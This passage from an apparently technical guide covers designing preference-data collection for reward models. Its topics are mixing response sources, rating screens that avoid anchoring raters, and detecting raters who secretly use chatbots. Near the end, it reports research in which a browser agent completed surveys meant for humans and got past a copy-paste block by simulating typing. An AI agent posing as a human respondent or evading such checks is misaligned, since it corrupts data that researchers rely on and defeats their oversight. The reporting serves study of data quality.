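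### Changing what is on the menu

The easiest remedy is to take responses from several unrelated models. If only the model in training overuses "AI", good answers from the others will mostly lack the word, and raters will often choose them. Mixing models doesn't help with habits that models share. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, yet when Zhang, Milli and colleagues relabelled them to favour a particular set of values, models trained on the result barely moved towards those values. Another risk is that if one model is much better than the others, raters will choose its formatting along with its content, and the reward model may simply learn to recognise that model's style. Developers should record which model wrote each response so that they can compare win rates by source.

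When people write the responses, no model chooses the content, and the responses contain things models seldom write. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Language models asked for more engaging answers added explicit reasoning, while the human answers that earned the most votes tended to stand out for emotion and expression. Raters may still reject the human answers. After a revision that removed overexplanation, AI answers won 67.4% of comparisons with human ones, even though people were more likely to recognise the human answers as human. If every comparison pairs a human answer with a model's, the reward model may therefore learn mainly that model prose is better. The physicians' unaided reference answers, which scored below the models' own, raise the same concern. Comparing human answers only with each other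 avoids this, but those pairs are even less like the text the reward model has to score. Writing answers also takes far longer than choosing between two.

A developer can also ask a single model for varied responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write four at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. Because the model writes them together, it is less likely to repeat itself. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. GPT-4o then labelled the responses according to a target set of values. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat their original versions on those values about 70–90% of the time, compared with roughly half the time after training on ordinary samples, including samples from 21 models. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, so the experiment tests whether models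 can learn a preference from these responses, not whether people like the result.

They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour and held conversations of two to four turns, choosing among four candidate responses at each turn. On the first turn, three candidates came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was an ordinary response from Llama. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so a developer can see where people disagree. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

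This method adds kinds of responses that were missing, but a model still writes all of them, including its guess at what a traditional person would like to read. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often than others. Raters may dislike environmental advice, or they may dislike getting it when they asked about something else, which could easily happen if a model is producing responses meant to be diverse. The labels alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

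Varied responses can also be worse. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) asked a Llama model for different answers one after another and trained it on pairs of them. It then won 21.4% of comparisons on a general test of helpfulness, compared with 26.9% after training on ordinary samples. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the test measured overall quality rather than coverage of values. But if the unusual viewpoint always comes with the weakest writing, the developer has recreated the problem that Hahm and colleagues studied.

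Edited pairs are the most direct way to find out why a response wins. An editor changes a single feature of a response, such as deleting a stray mention of AI, and asks the rater to choose between the two versions. Because nothing else differs, a consistent preference must be due to that feature. The similar-content pairs that exposed GPT-4.1's bias against the word "AI" used the same principle. But someone has to suspect a feature before they can edit it. Software from Movva and colleagues can suggest candidates, but the features it found gave only 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing, so its list will miss some of what influences the labels. A model that does the editing may also change other things, so human editors are safer but more expensive.

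Asking raters for their reasons is cheaper than editing but less reliable. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of written explanations matched at least one feature that the software had found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of PRISM, found that people's reasons followed the qualities they perceived in responses, but their stated priorities had almost no relation to measurable features of the text. If a rater writes "clearer", the developer still doesn't know whether the wording or the bullet points made the response seem clearer.

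### What outside responses cost

All these remedies move the comparisons away from what the model would normally write, which can make the comparisons less useful for training. A reward model is most accurate on the kind of text it learned from. One trained only on short answers has little basis for scoring the long ones that the language model later writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward model fitted to earlier responses can misdirect training as the language model changes, even with unlimited data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found that repeatedly adapting the reward model to the latest responses made training faster and improved the results.

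The language model may also learn little from text it would never produce. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), models gave their own responses a higher probability than responses from outside sources in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, ranking a fixed set of responses may not correct errors that appear only in the model's own writing.

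By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that carried over well to a new model. The reward estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its developers calibrated it on answers from four other models and then froze it. Across 25,600 answers from the new model during training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy. The questions had an answer key, though, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

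Li and Khashabi provide the most useful comparison because they changed only the source of the responses and kept the training method the same. For one Llama model, on-policy pairs raised the win rate by 5.72 points in mathematics and 7.02 in coding relative to outside pairs, but lowered it by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations. Using outside responses to keep feedback independent therefore seems to hurt performance least on open-ended tasks, where human raters matter most.

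With the number of pairs held fixed, an even mix of the two sources beat the other proportions tried. *AIR* (2025) also favours a mixture, but within each pair. Pairs that matched one of the model's own responses with an outside response scored 1.38 points higher on *AIR*'s benchmarks than pairs of only outside responses, and 2.56 points higher than pairs of only the model's own.

The benefit depends on how good the model already is. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), responses from a much stronger model were better training material than on-policy ones for a lightly trained model, but worse for models that had already learned to follow instructions. All three studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and at least two used a reward model instead of people to label the responses. A developer with a much larger model should treat an even split as a starting point and test it.

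### Splitting 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons for open-ended questions. The model being trained tends to use sports metaphors in its better answers. Raters neither like nor dislike the metaphors, so ideally the reward model would give no credit for them.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of responses, all from the model being trained. In 400 pairs, exactly one response has a metaphor, and that response wins 380 times because it is the better answer. If the developer replaces half the pairs with pairs of outside responses, the model's half has 200 pairs in which only one response has a metaphor, and that response wins 190 times. In the outside half, metaphors are rarer and unrelated to quality, so only 50 pairs have a metaphor in exactly one response, and that response wins 25 times. Finally, the developer replaces 100 of the outside pairs with edited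 pairs that differ only in the metaphor, and raters split 50–50 on them. The last column gives the score advantage that the Bradley–Terry formula would assign to metaphors if it considered nothing else.

| Own / outside / edited pairs | Pairs with one metaphor | Metaphor wins | Share | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 400 | 380 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 500 / 500 / 0 | 250 | 215 | 86% | 1.82 |
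| 500 / 400 / 100 | 340 | 260 | 76% | 1.18 |

The even split reduces the false signal, but much of it remains. In 190 pairs from the model's own half, only the winner has a metaphor. Those pairs make up 19% of the whole dataset, and 5% was enough in the experiment with "AI". Getting below 5% by dilution alone would mean using no more than about 130 of the model's own pairs, which would give up most of the benefit of on-policy data.

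The edited pairs probably help more than the table suggests. A real reward model scores the whole response, so it can give weight to quality as well as to the metaphor. In the model's own pairs, quality and metaphor nearly always occur together, so either could explain why a response won. The responses in each edited pair are equal in quality, so a reward model that strongly favoured metaphors would make confident mistakes on half of these pairs. Training penalises those mistakes and shifts weight towards quality. This works only for habits the developer has noticed, so the outside pairs are included partly to address habits nobody has noticed.

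For open-ended questions, a reasonable first plan is 500 pairs of the model's own responses, 400 pairs of outside responses and 100 edited pairs. Raters could compare some of the outside responses with the model's own instead of with each other, as in *AIR*. If the tasks are mostly mathematics or code, more of the pairs should be the model's own responses.

The developer should also have raters label another 100 pairs of the model's newest responses, and keep those pairs out of training, to test whether the reward model still predicts raters' preferences. If it matches the raters on 80 of the 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. A sample this size would show if the reward model had stopped working on the new responses, but it would miss a small loss of accuracy.

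## Designing a rating screen that does not suggest the answer

Raters usually see more than a prompt and two responses. The software may also show a recommended label, a model-written critique, the models' names, other people's scores, or a slider with a preset value. Each of these can change the label a rater chooses. They are easy to remove, but some help raters notice errors.

### Suggested and pre-filled labels

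The theme-labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues tested suggested labels with 410 raters, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, the 200 excerpts were about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raters marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt under each of four conditions, and each person worked under only one condition. The control group saw no suggestions. The second group saw a list of themes chosen by GPT-4 after the words "Suggested tags:". The third group saw the same list after the words "Suggested tags from AI:". The fourth group saw GPT-4's themes highlighted among the options.

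The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the raters had also chosen.

| Raters who chose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Researchers often combine five raters' labels by keeping those that at least three raters chose. Under that rule, raters endorsed about twice as many of GPT-4's labels when they had seen those labels as suggestions. The 38% in the last row came from the group with highlighted labels. Seeing the same advice made raters agree with each other more, as it did with the veterinary radiologists.

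The aided labels also made GPT-4 look more accurate, as measured by F1. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the raters also chose, with recall, the share of the raters' labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model assigns ten labels, unaided raters choose eight, and four labels appear in both sets. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/8, and F1 is 0.44. If raters who see the model's suggestions choose ten labels, including eight of the model's, then precision, recall and F1 all rise to 0.8, although the model's output hasn't changed. This is how GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama 3.1 also reached 0.79 when raters saw its suggestions instead.

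The effect varied a lot between themes. GPT-4 and the unaided raters already agreed well about which speakers were discussing life after the pandemic, and the F1 score stayed at 0.81 when raters saw suggestions. For health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Unaided raters found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while raters with suggestions found 19. Either count could be closer to the truth, since the themes are open to interpretation and paid raters may overlook some of them. But a developer can't use raters who have seen GPT-4's labels to find out whether it overuses a theme.

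Telling raters that the suggested labels came from an AI made little difference. They found the labels about as helpful, spent almost the same time on each excerpt (79 seconds compared with 78), and still adopted most of GPT-4's labels. Developers shouldn't expect an "AI-generated" notice to protect a rater's judgment.

The suggestions didn't save time either. Unaided raters averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with highlighted labels averaged 66. However, aided raters also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. Aided raters felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided raters.

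Experts working through long documents may save much more time. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interview transcripts. Excluding one expert whose work was interrupted, they covered 225 words a minute with GPT-4's suggestions and 96 without. But all four experts also agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its suggestions, though one only slightly more, and their average kappa with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72.

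The neutral design leaves every option unselected and accepts a rating only after the rater has made a choice. Pre-filling an answer is especially risky because a label the rater never touched looks the same in the data as one they considered and accepted.

### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

If a project does use suggestions, the effort needed to reject one matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong.

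The researchers varied three things at random. Half the raters had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to say it was wrong. The first three figures each rater saw were either all correct or all wrong. Half the raters could also earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

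Raters judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly, whereas someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. The researchers also measured undercorrection, the share of wrong figures that a rater accepts. When rejecting a figure required extra typing, raters rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so undercorrection rose. Overall accuracy also rose, from 66% to 68%, but this difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for other factors. The extra typing therefore brought the labels closer to the AI's without making them less accurate.

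The bonus had no meaningful effect. Raters whose first three figures were all wrong were also no better at catching the next mistake. The type of error mattered much more. Raters caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. The errors in a fluent chatbot answer are probably more like this last kind.

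A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results. Raters who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI, which is a reason not to assume that ordinary paid raters will be suspicious of suggestions.

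Every rater in this experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell from it how many errors the suggestions caused. Its practical lesson is that disagreeing with a suggestion should take no more effort than agreeing. Some preference projects might ask for a written reason only when a rater disagrees with the recommended response, which lets a tired rater finish sooner by agreeing. The software should ask for a reason in both cases or in neither. Another option, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest, is to have one group decide whether a suggestion is right and a separate group write the corrections.

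Good suggestions can also improve labels, and raters don't always follow them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students judge whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. Students without suggestions matched experts' labels on 71% of test tweets, compared with 91% for those who saw suggestions from a model trained on experts' labels. Agreement between students rose from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.78. Students accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so there was no sign that they were becoming less critical. They often corrected the model when it mistook an unrelated tweet for a comment on the measures.

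But the test favoured the suggestions, because its tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The model's suggestions matched the experts on 97% of them, whereas it was right on only 68% of tweets held back from training. The students' 91% therefore shows the benefit of suggestions that are nearly always right, which a developer can't count on when collecting feedback on a model's mistakes.

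### Predicted ratings and other people's scores

These experiments all used questions with correct answers, or at least with written rules for labelling. Older research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, is closer to preference data because it concerns taste. Many of these systems show people a prediction of how much they will like something and later ask them to rate it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites studies from 2003 and 2013 in which people's ratings shifted towards the displayed prediction. The later study, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reported three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes.

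In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested whether a different display would solve the problem. Participants first rated some jokes, and a recommender system used those ratings to predict how they would rate others. The researchers secretly raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star. They then compared participants' ratings of jokes with raised predictions to their ratings of jokes with lowered ones, adjusting for the system's original predictions.

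When the prediction appeared as a precise number, ratings were 0.80 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. The two distortions were two stars apart, so ratings moved about 0.4 stars for each star of distortion. Vague numbers had almost as much influence, with a gap of 0.77 stars. Showing stars without a number reduced the gap to 0.67, and showing a precise graphic such as a bar reduced it to 0.49. None of the seven displays removed the effect, though a binary display had the smallest gap, at 0.45.

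A second experiment also varied how people gave their own ratings. The gap was 0.79 stars when both the prediction and the response were numeric, 0.70 when both were graphic, and 0.49 or 0.55 when the formats differed. A rating screen that shows a model's score of "8 out of 10" above a box asking for a score out of 10 is therefore a poor design. The binary display's good result may also not hold for a rater who sees "A is better" and then clicks A or B, because people in the first experiment didn't answer in the same binary form.

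The number seems to bias ratings more than the recommendation itself. Adomavicius and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of personalized and aggregate top-N recommendation lists on user preference ratings*, did not find the same bias when people saw lists of top recommendations.

An average score from other raters could anchor a rater in the same way as a predicted score. If the earlier raters saw a model's suggestions, the average can also pass on the model's influence to someone whose own screen shows none. The simplest solution is to hide all scores until the rater has submitted a judgment, and preferably until they have finished the batch.

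Feedback on raters' performance needs the same attention. Suppose a developer warns raters when they disagree too often with reference answers that came from people who had reviewed a model's labels. Raters who want to keep the job will learn to agree with the model, even if they never see its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues built their comprehension checks from questions on which almost all of at least 15 people had agreed in a preliminary exercise. A developer can do the same if the people who answer the preliminary questions work without suggestions.

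### Names, order and sliders

A model's name can affect a rating if the rater has an opinion about the company or expects a newer version to be better. Developers should replace names with neutral letters and assign the letters at random, so that "A" doesn't always mean the latest model. They also need to search the responses for places where a model names itself. Even with names hidden, an experienced rater may still recognise a model by its style.

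The order of the responses lets the model influence the ratings only when the order depends on the model. Suppose that 55% of raters choose the left-hand response when two responses are equally good, and the software always puts the newest model's response on the left. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will learn to score the newest model's response 0.20 higher than an equally good response from another model. If the software chooses the side at random for each rater, the preference for the left adds some noise but favours neither model. The software should record which side it used so that the developer can check that the assignment was random. It should also show both responses at the same time, because otherwise a faster model's response will appear first.

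The order in which raters see items can also affect their ratings. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) reports that people in two real rating systems tended to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one. The effect faded as the number of ratings between the two grew. If raters score responses one at a time, the software should shuffle the items separately for each person, so that one model's answers don't always follow another's weak ones.

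If the software starts a slider at the model's predicted score, it suggests that score to the rater. Starting the slider in the middle avoids this, but a rater who skips the question then leaves a rating of 50 that looks deliberate. A better slider has no handle until the rater clicks on the line and, like PRISM's, no visible numbers.

Not every detail of a rating screen has a noticeable effect. MovieLens, a film-rating site, used to explain each rating in a legend at the top of the page. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), broad trends in the ratings didn't change when the site removed the legend. That comparison could have missed changes for particular films, but developers should probably worry about displayed predictions before the wording of a scale.

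### Critiques and summaries

A critique gives the rater reasons as well as a recommendation, so it can be both more useful than a suggested label and harder to resist. A rater can check some critiques directly, for example by running a program that is said to crash on empty input. But when a critique describes one condolence letter as "warmer and more sincere", the rater can only check this against their own reaction, which the critique may already have changed.

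*Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) studied 129 paid contractors choosing among recommendations with written explanations, and found that biasing the explanations changed their choices. A model that critiques its own responses might introduce a similar bias, even if nobody asks it to, by describing the response it favours in more detail.

A summary can also influence raters by leaving things out. In an earlier stage of Choi and colleagues' study, four experts identified the topics covered in the interviews. The two who started with GPT-4's list of topics together settled on 12, while the two who worked without it settled on 27. Each expert read their own assigned document, so differences between the documents may explain part of the gap. But the experts with GPT-4's list mostly grouped or removed its topics and added few of their own. All four experts agreed on a final list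 of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it took up only a small part of the interviews.

A rater who reads an AI summary of two long responses may never compare them on a feature that the summary omits. The neutral design shows both responses in full, with the source material if the rater needs it to check them. When the material is too long to read, a search box or a set of exact quotations is safer than a summary. A model may have selected the quotations, so they aren't completely neutral, but the rater can open the original and read around them.

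### When AI help is worth the loss of independence

The best argument for AI help is that unaided raters miss errors, as they did in the fact-checking experiments on Gemini's sentences. They may also approve a program they can't read or a medical claim they have no time to look up.

Skywork AI let the raters of its preference dataset use search engines, leading chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Raters were not allowed to rely entirely on a model and were responsible for the final judgment. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a model run the program. They also saw notes that AI models had written about each comparison, including the qualities a good answer should have and instructions for judging it.

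The company tested three labelling methods by having the same raters use each one on a similar set of pairs, then training a reward model on each set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. It gained 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and two responses, 1.1 when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they followed the full rules and could use search and AI tools. Scores from the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the raters worked on them, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to dismiss.

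This is good evidence that tools can make preference data more useful, but raters gained a search engine and AI assistants at the same time, so we can't tell how much the assistants contributed. Search alone might have provided much of the benefit. The result is also better evidence about facts than about taste, because around three-quarters of the company's pairs had a fairly objective answer and its raters prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs.

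Raters could ask models for help, but to save time the company also had models judge many objective responses correct or incorrect in advance, so that raters could read them without consulting a model themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call the result "human annotation". The raters' labels later served as examples for AI models that labelled many more pairs, so a mistake a rater accepted from a chatbot could spread well beyond the original item. Anyone buying or reusing data described as human should ask which tools the raters had.

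Giving a rater AI help is reasonable when the rater can check it against something outside the model, such as a test, a calculation or a cited document. It is much harder to justify for tone, tact or political balance, where the developer wants to measure the rater's own reaction. When a response raises both kinds of question, the developer can split the work between two people. The first uses AI tools to check the facts and records only what they have confirmed, for example that response A gives the wrong dose. The second sees that note, but no AI verdict, and decides which response is better. This takes a second person's time, though the first can check facts for several raters at once.

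AI help for raters should preferably come from a model other than the one in training, so that the trained model doesn't influence ratings of its own work. This protects the ratings only partly, since models share many tendencies. The software should also save exactly what each rater saw. A developer who knows only that "AI assistance was available" can't later separate the labels that a critique influenced from those it didn't.

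### Two opposed critiques, or one on request

Developers might try to keep the benefit of critiques while reducing their influence on raters, for example by balancing them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives or the model's confidence might make raters less likely to converge on the model's labels, but they didn't test either.

Balancing suggestions across raters keeps the suggestions from favouring the model's choice, but they still make a real preference look weaker. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response A when they work alone. The software recommends A to half of them and B to the other half, and 30% of those who disagree with the recommendation follow it anyway. A then wins 79% of the time in the first group and 49% in the second, or 64% overall. This reduces A's score advantage, measured in log-odds, from 0.85 to 0.58.

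Showing each rater critiques of both responses should work better than showing a critique of only one, because no rater sees a one-sided case. But the two responses may not deserve equal criticism. If A contains a dangerous error and B is sound, a model that has to criticise both will probably find something trivial to say about B, and a hurried rater may conclude that the two are equally flawed. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* raises the possibility that explanations giving both good and bad points encourage people to try lower-ranked options. Even balanced critiques may therefore change which response raters choose.

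The other idea is to hide the critique behind a button, so that confident raters can ignore it and stuck raters can ask for help. But raters are most likely to ask when they have no settled view, which is also when they are most easily swayed by a suggestion. Someone paid by the item might press the button every time because following a critique is faster than reading the item. Saving the rater's first judgment before the button becomes available would at least preserve an unaided label.

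A small trial could answer most of these questions for a particular project. The developer prepares two sets of response pairs. In the first, an editor has added a factual error to one response in each pair. In the second, the paired responses are equally accurate and differ only in tone. The developer randomly assigns each rater one of four screens, which show no critique, a critique favouring the model's choice, critiques of both responses, or a critique on request. Comparing results across the screens shows how much critiques help raters choose the accurate response in the first set, and how far they move raters towards the model's preference in the second.

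With 400 ratings per screen for each set, the margin of error on the difference between two screens is about 7 percentage points, and somewhat more if each person rates many pairs. The developer should compare everyone whose screen had the button with everyone who saw no critique. Comparing only those who pressed it would be misleading, because they probably found their items harder.

Suppose raters catch 50% of the planted errors alone, 75% with a single critique and 70% when they can request a critique with a button. If their choices about tone also stay within a few percentage points of their unaided choices, the button keeps most of the benefit while leaving their judgments mostly independent. If it shifts those choices by 15 points, the developer should offer it only for factual questions.

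## Keeping raters from using AI while they work

Even when the rating screen offers no AI help, a rater can open a chatbot in another tab or on a phone. A developer can record AI help that the project permits, but when raters use AI secretly, the developer doesn't know which labels it influenced or which model they used.

### What a chatbot leaves behind

Raters' use of AI is easier to detect when they have to submit writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which contractors for OpenAI read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. If a chatbot writes the summary or critique, the text tends to have recognisable patterns and to appear in the box all at once, because the rater pastes it. Using a chatbot to write complete answers leaves even more evidence of this kind, but using one to choose between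 A and B leaves almost none, since a click looks the same whoever made the decision.

Asking raters to explain their choices in order to catch AI use mostly tests who wrote the explanation, which may not be who made the choice. A rater might read carefully, pick A, and ask a chatbot to tidy up two sentences of explanation. The text would then look suspicious even though the label is independent. This case may be common. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites interviews with 17 participants in online studies, who used language models to polish their answers and not to create them. Another rater might ask a chatbot which response is better and then defend its choice in their own words, and that explanation would look fine even though the chatbot made the choice.

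### How common it is

The contractors that Cox interviewed for 404 Media in September 2026 described dismissals for AI use as routine. One said people lost their jobs for it "all the time". Two of them worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor's contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and the company says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. These accounts don't show what share of contractors were dismissed. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so even a large number of dismissals could be a small share.

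New Scientist had investigated the same practice a few months earlier. According to an Albanian summary from 8 July, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), the magazine found that many people paid to train advanced models were using chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. In passages from the investigation that Infrapink reposted on a forum, a worker called Alice says that only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual giveaways. Another, called Bob, secretly used AI while working for the training platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same.

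Researchers have tried to measure AI use on the platforms where they recruit people for surveys and small jobs. The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who in 2023 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise texts and used a classifier and keystroke records to look for AI writing. They estimated that AI had done 33–46% of the work, though the experiment had only 44 workers, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so AI use was probably higher than usual for the time.

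Xu and Malkin ran a more ordinary survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text of similar length, who had pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 people on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some were working together. The higher figure is therefore better evidence about MTurk than about paid raters in general.

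A study funded by Prolific found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In a test, the tool recognised all 125 surveys that chatbots completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But the study mainly looked for chatbots that fill in surveys by themselves, a narrower problem than people pasting in an answer or two. It also used participants with high approval ratings. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool.

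Asking online workers whether they use AI gives inconsistent results. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted it, although copy-and-paste records flagged five. Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed it.

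All of these estimates concern surveys or written text. None covers people choosing between two responses, where AI use would be easier and the same methods would miss most of it. Developers can't assume that a rate measured on Prolific or MTurk applies to their own raters, so they have to check.

### From a polite request to a supervised room

Asking raters not to use AI costs nothing and collects no private data. Xu and Malkin told one group on Prolific that the research needed the real opinions of real people, and had them agree to work without AI. None of the 50 people in that group were flagged for AI use, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, but the difference could easily be chance. The request had a clearer effect on software agents that operate a web browser, which Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Claude's agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but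 refused all 30 times when the survey asked for people only. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completions to 7. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that asking people not to use AI can give them the idea of using it.

The instruction should say exactly what counts as AI. Cox saw OpenAI project documents that forbid the people who review raters' work from using even Grammarly or AI translation. Without a rule that specific, a rater working in a second language could reasonably think a translation tool was allowed. Managers also have to apply the rule consistently. Bob said Outlier's management wavered between light tolerance and an outright ban.

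Better pay and more time give raters less reason to cheat. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier advertised work in the UK for less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and that pay could be even lower while people learned a project. A rater wrote in The Spinoff that hourly pay suddenly fell from $40 to $35. The company also cut the time it paid for at the full rate and paid barely the minimum wage for any extra time a task needed, so a rater who reads slowly earns less per hour than one who uses a chatbot to finish faster.

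Paying by the hour at a realistic pace removes this incentive, though it gives the developer fewer labels for the money. Raising pay from $15 to $20 an hour adds a third to the wage bill. Unlike monitoring, hourly pay doesn't invade raters' privacy or lead to false accusations. But there is little evidence that it works. Xu and Malkin doubled both the length of their survey and the pay and saw no increase in AI use, but ten minutes is much shorter than a full shift. Raters also use AI for reasons other than money. A contractor dismissed for using AI told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

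Typing and timing records are the first measure that can catch a rater using AI. They cost little once the software exists, but they have to be interpreted carefully. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30.7% of participants who were able to copy or paste did so at least once, so flagging all of them would have accused many honest people. Counting how often people left the survey page also produced many false alarms and missed many suspected AI users.

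Fast completion may be a misleading sign of AI use, though many people look for it. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign, and the reviewers of OpenAI's contractors look for it too. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, and most of the suspected users were on MTurk, where other things differed as well, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster. Raters may finish quickly because they are clicking at random or because they are experienced.

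Keystroke records also store text that people typed and then deleted, so raters need to know about them in advance. The records do little to detect AI use when raters only pick an option, because a rater can photograph the screen with a phone and ask a chatbot which option to pick without copying, pasting or typing anything on the work computer.

AI-writing detectors don't solve the problem. One of the documents Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other detector, because detectors are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the rater, since that would help cheats hide. This is sensible for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest rater with no way to answer the accusation.

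False accusations are a serious problem when most raters are honest. Suppose 8% of 1,000 raters use AI, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 64 people who used AI and 46 who didn't, so 42% of those flagged are innocent. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 had rejected workers' submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 7 had withheld payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including suspects. A developer can do the same, set the doubtful labels aside, and end a contract only after a person has looked at several kinds of evidence and heard the rater's side.

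Blocking copy and paste is stricter, but it worked poorly when Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on MTurk. At least 27.5% still seemed to use AI. That figure isn't comparable with the 83.7%, because the usual signs of AI use depend on pasting, so Xu and Malkin had to judge these responses individually. In 29.4% of responses, people answered open questions with a bare "yes" or "no" or something irrelevant. Keystroke data was missing from 13.7% of responses, probably because the participants had disabled the script. Claude's browser agent got past the block by simulating typing. Blocking also inconveniences honest raters who write in another program, and it has no effect on raters who only have to click.

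Screen monitoring can detect AI use even when raters only click their answers, but it misses chatbots used on a phone. Outlier used a tool called Hubstaff that takes screenshots at random intervals, and Bob searched these for chatbots. If the tool takes a screenshot every ten minutes on average and a rater has a chatbot visible for 20 seconds per item, the chance of catching any one use is about 3%. The chance of catching the rater at least once is 49% over 20 such items and 96% over 100. Random screenshots therefore tend to catch raters who cheat constantly and miss those who cheat only on hard items.

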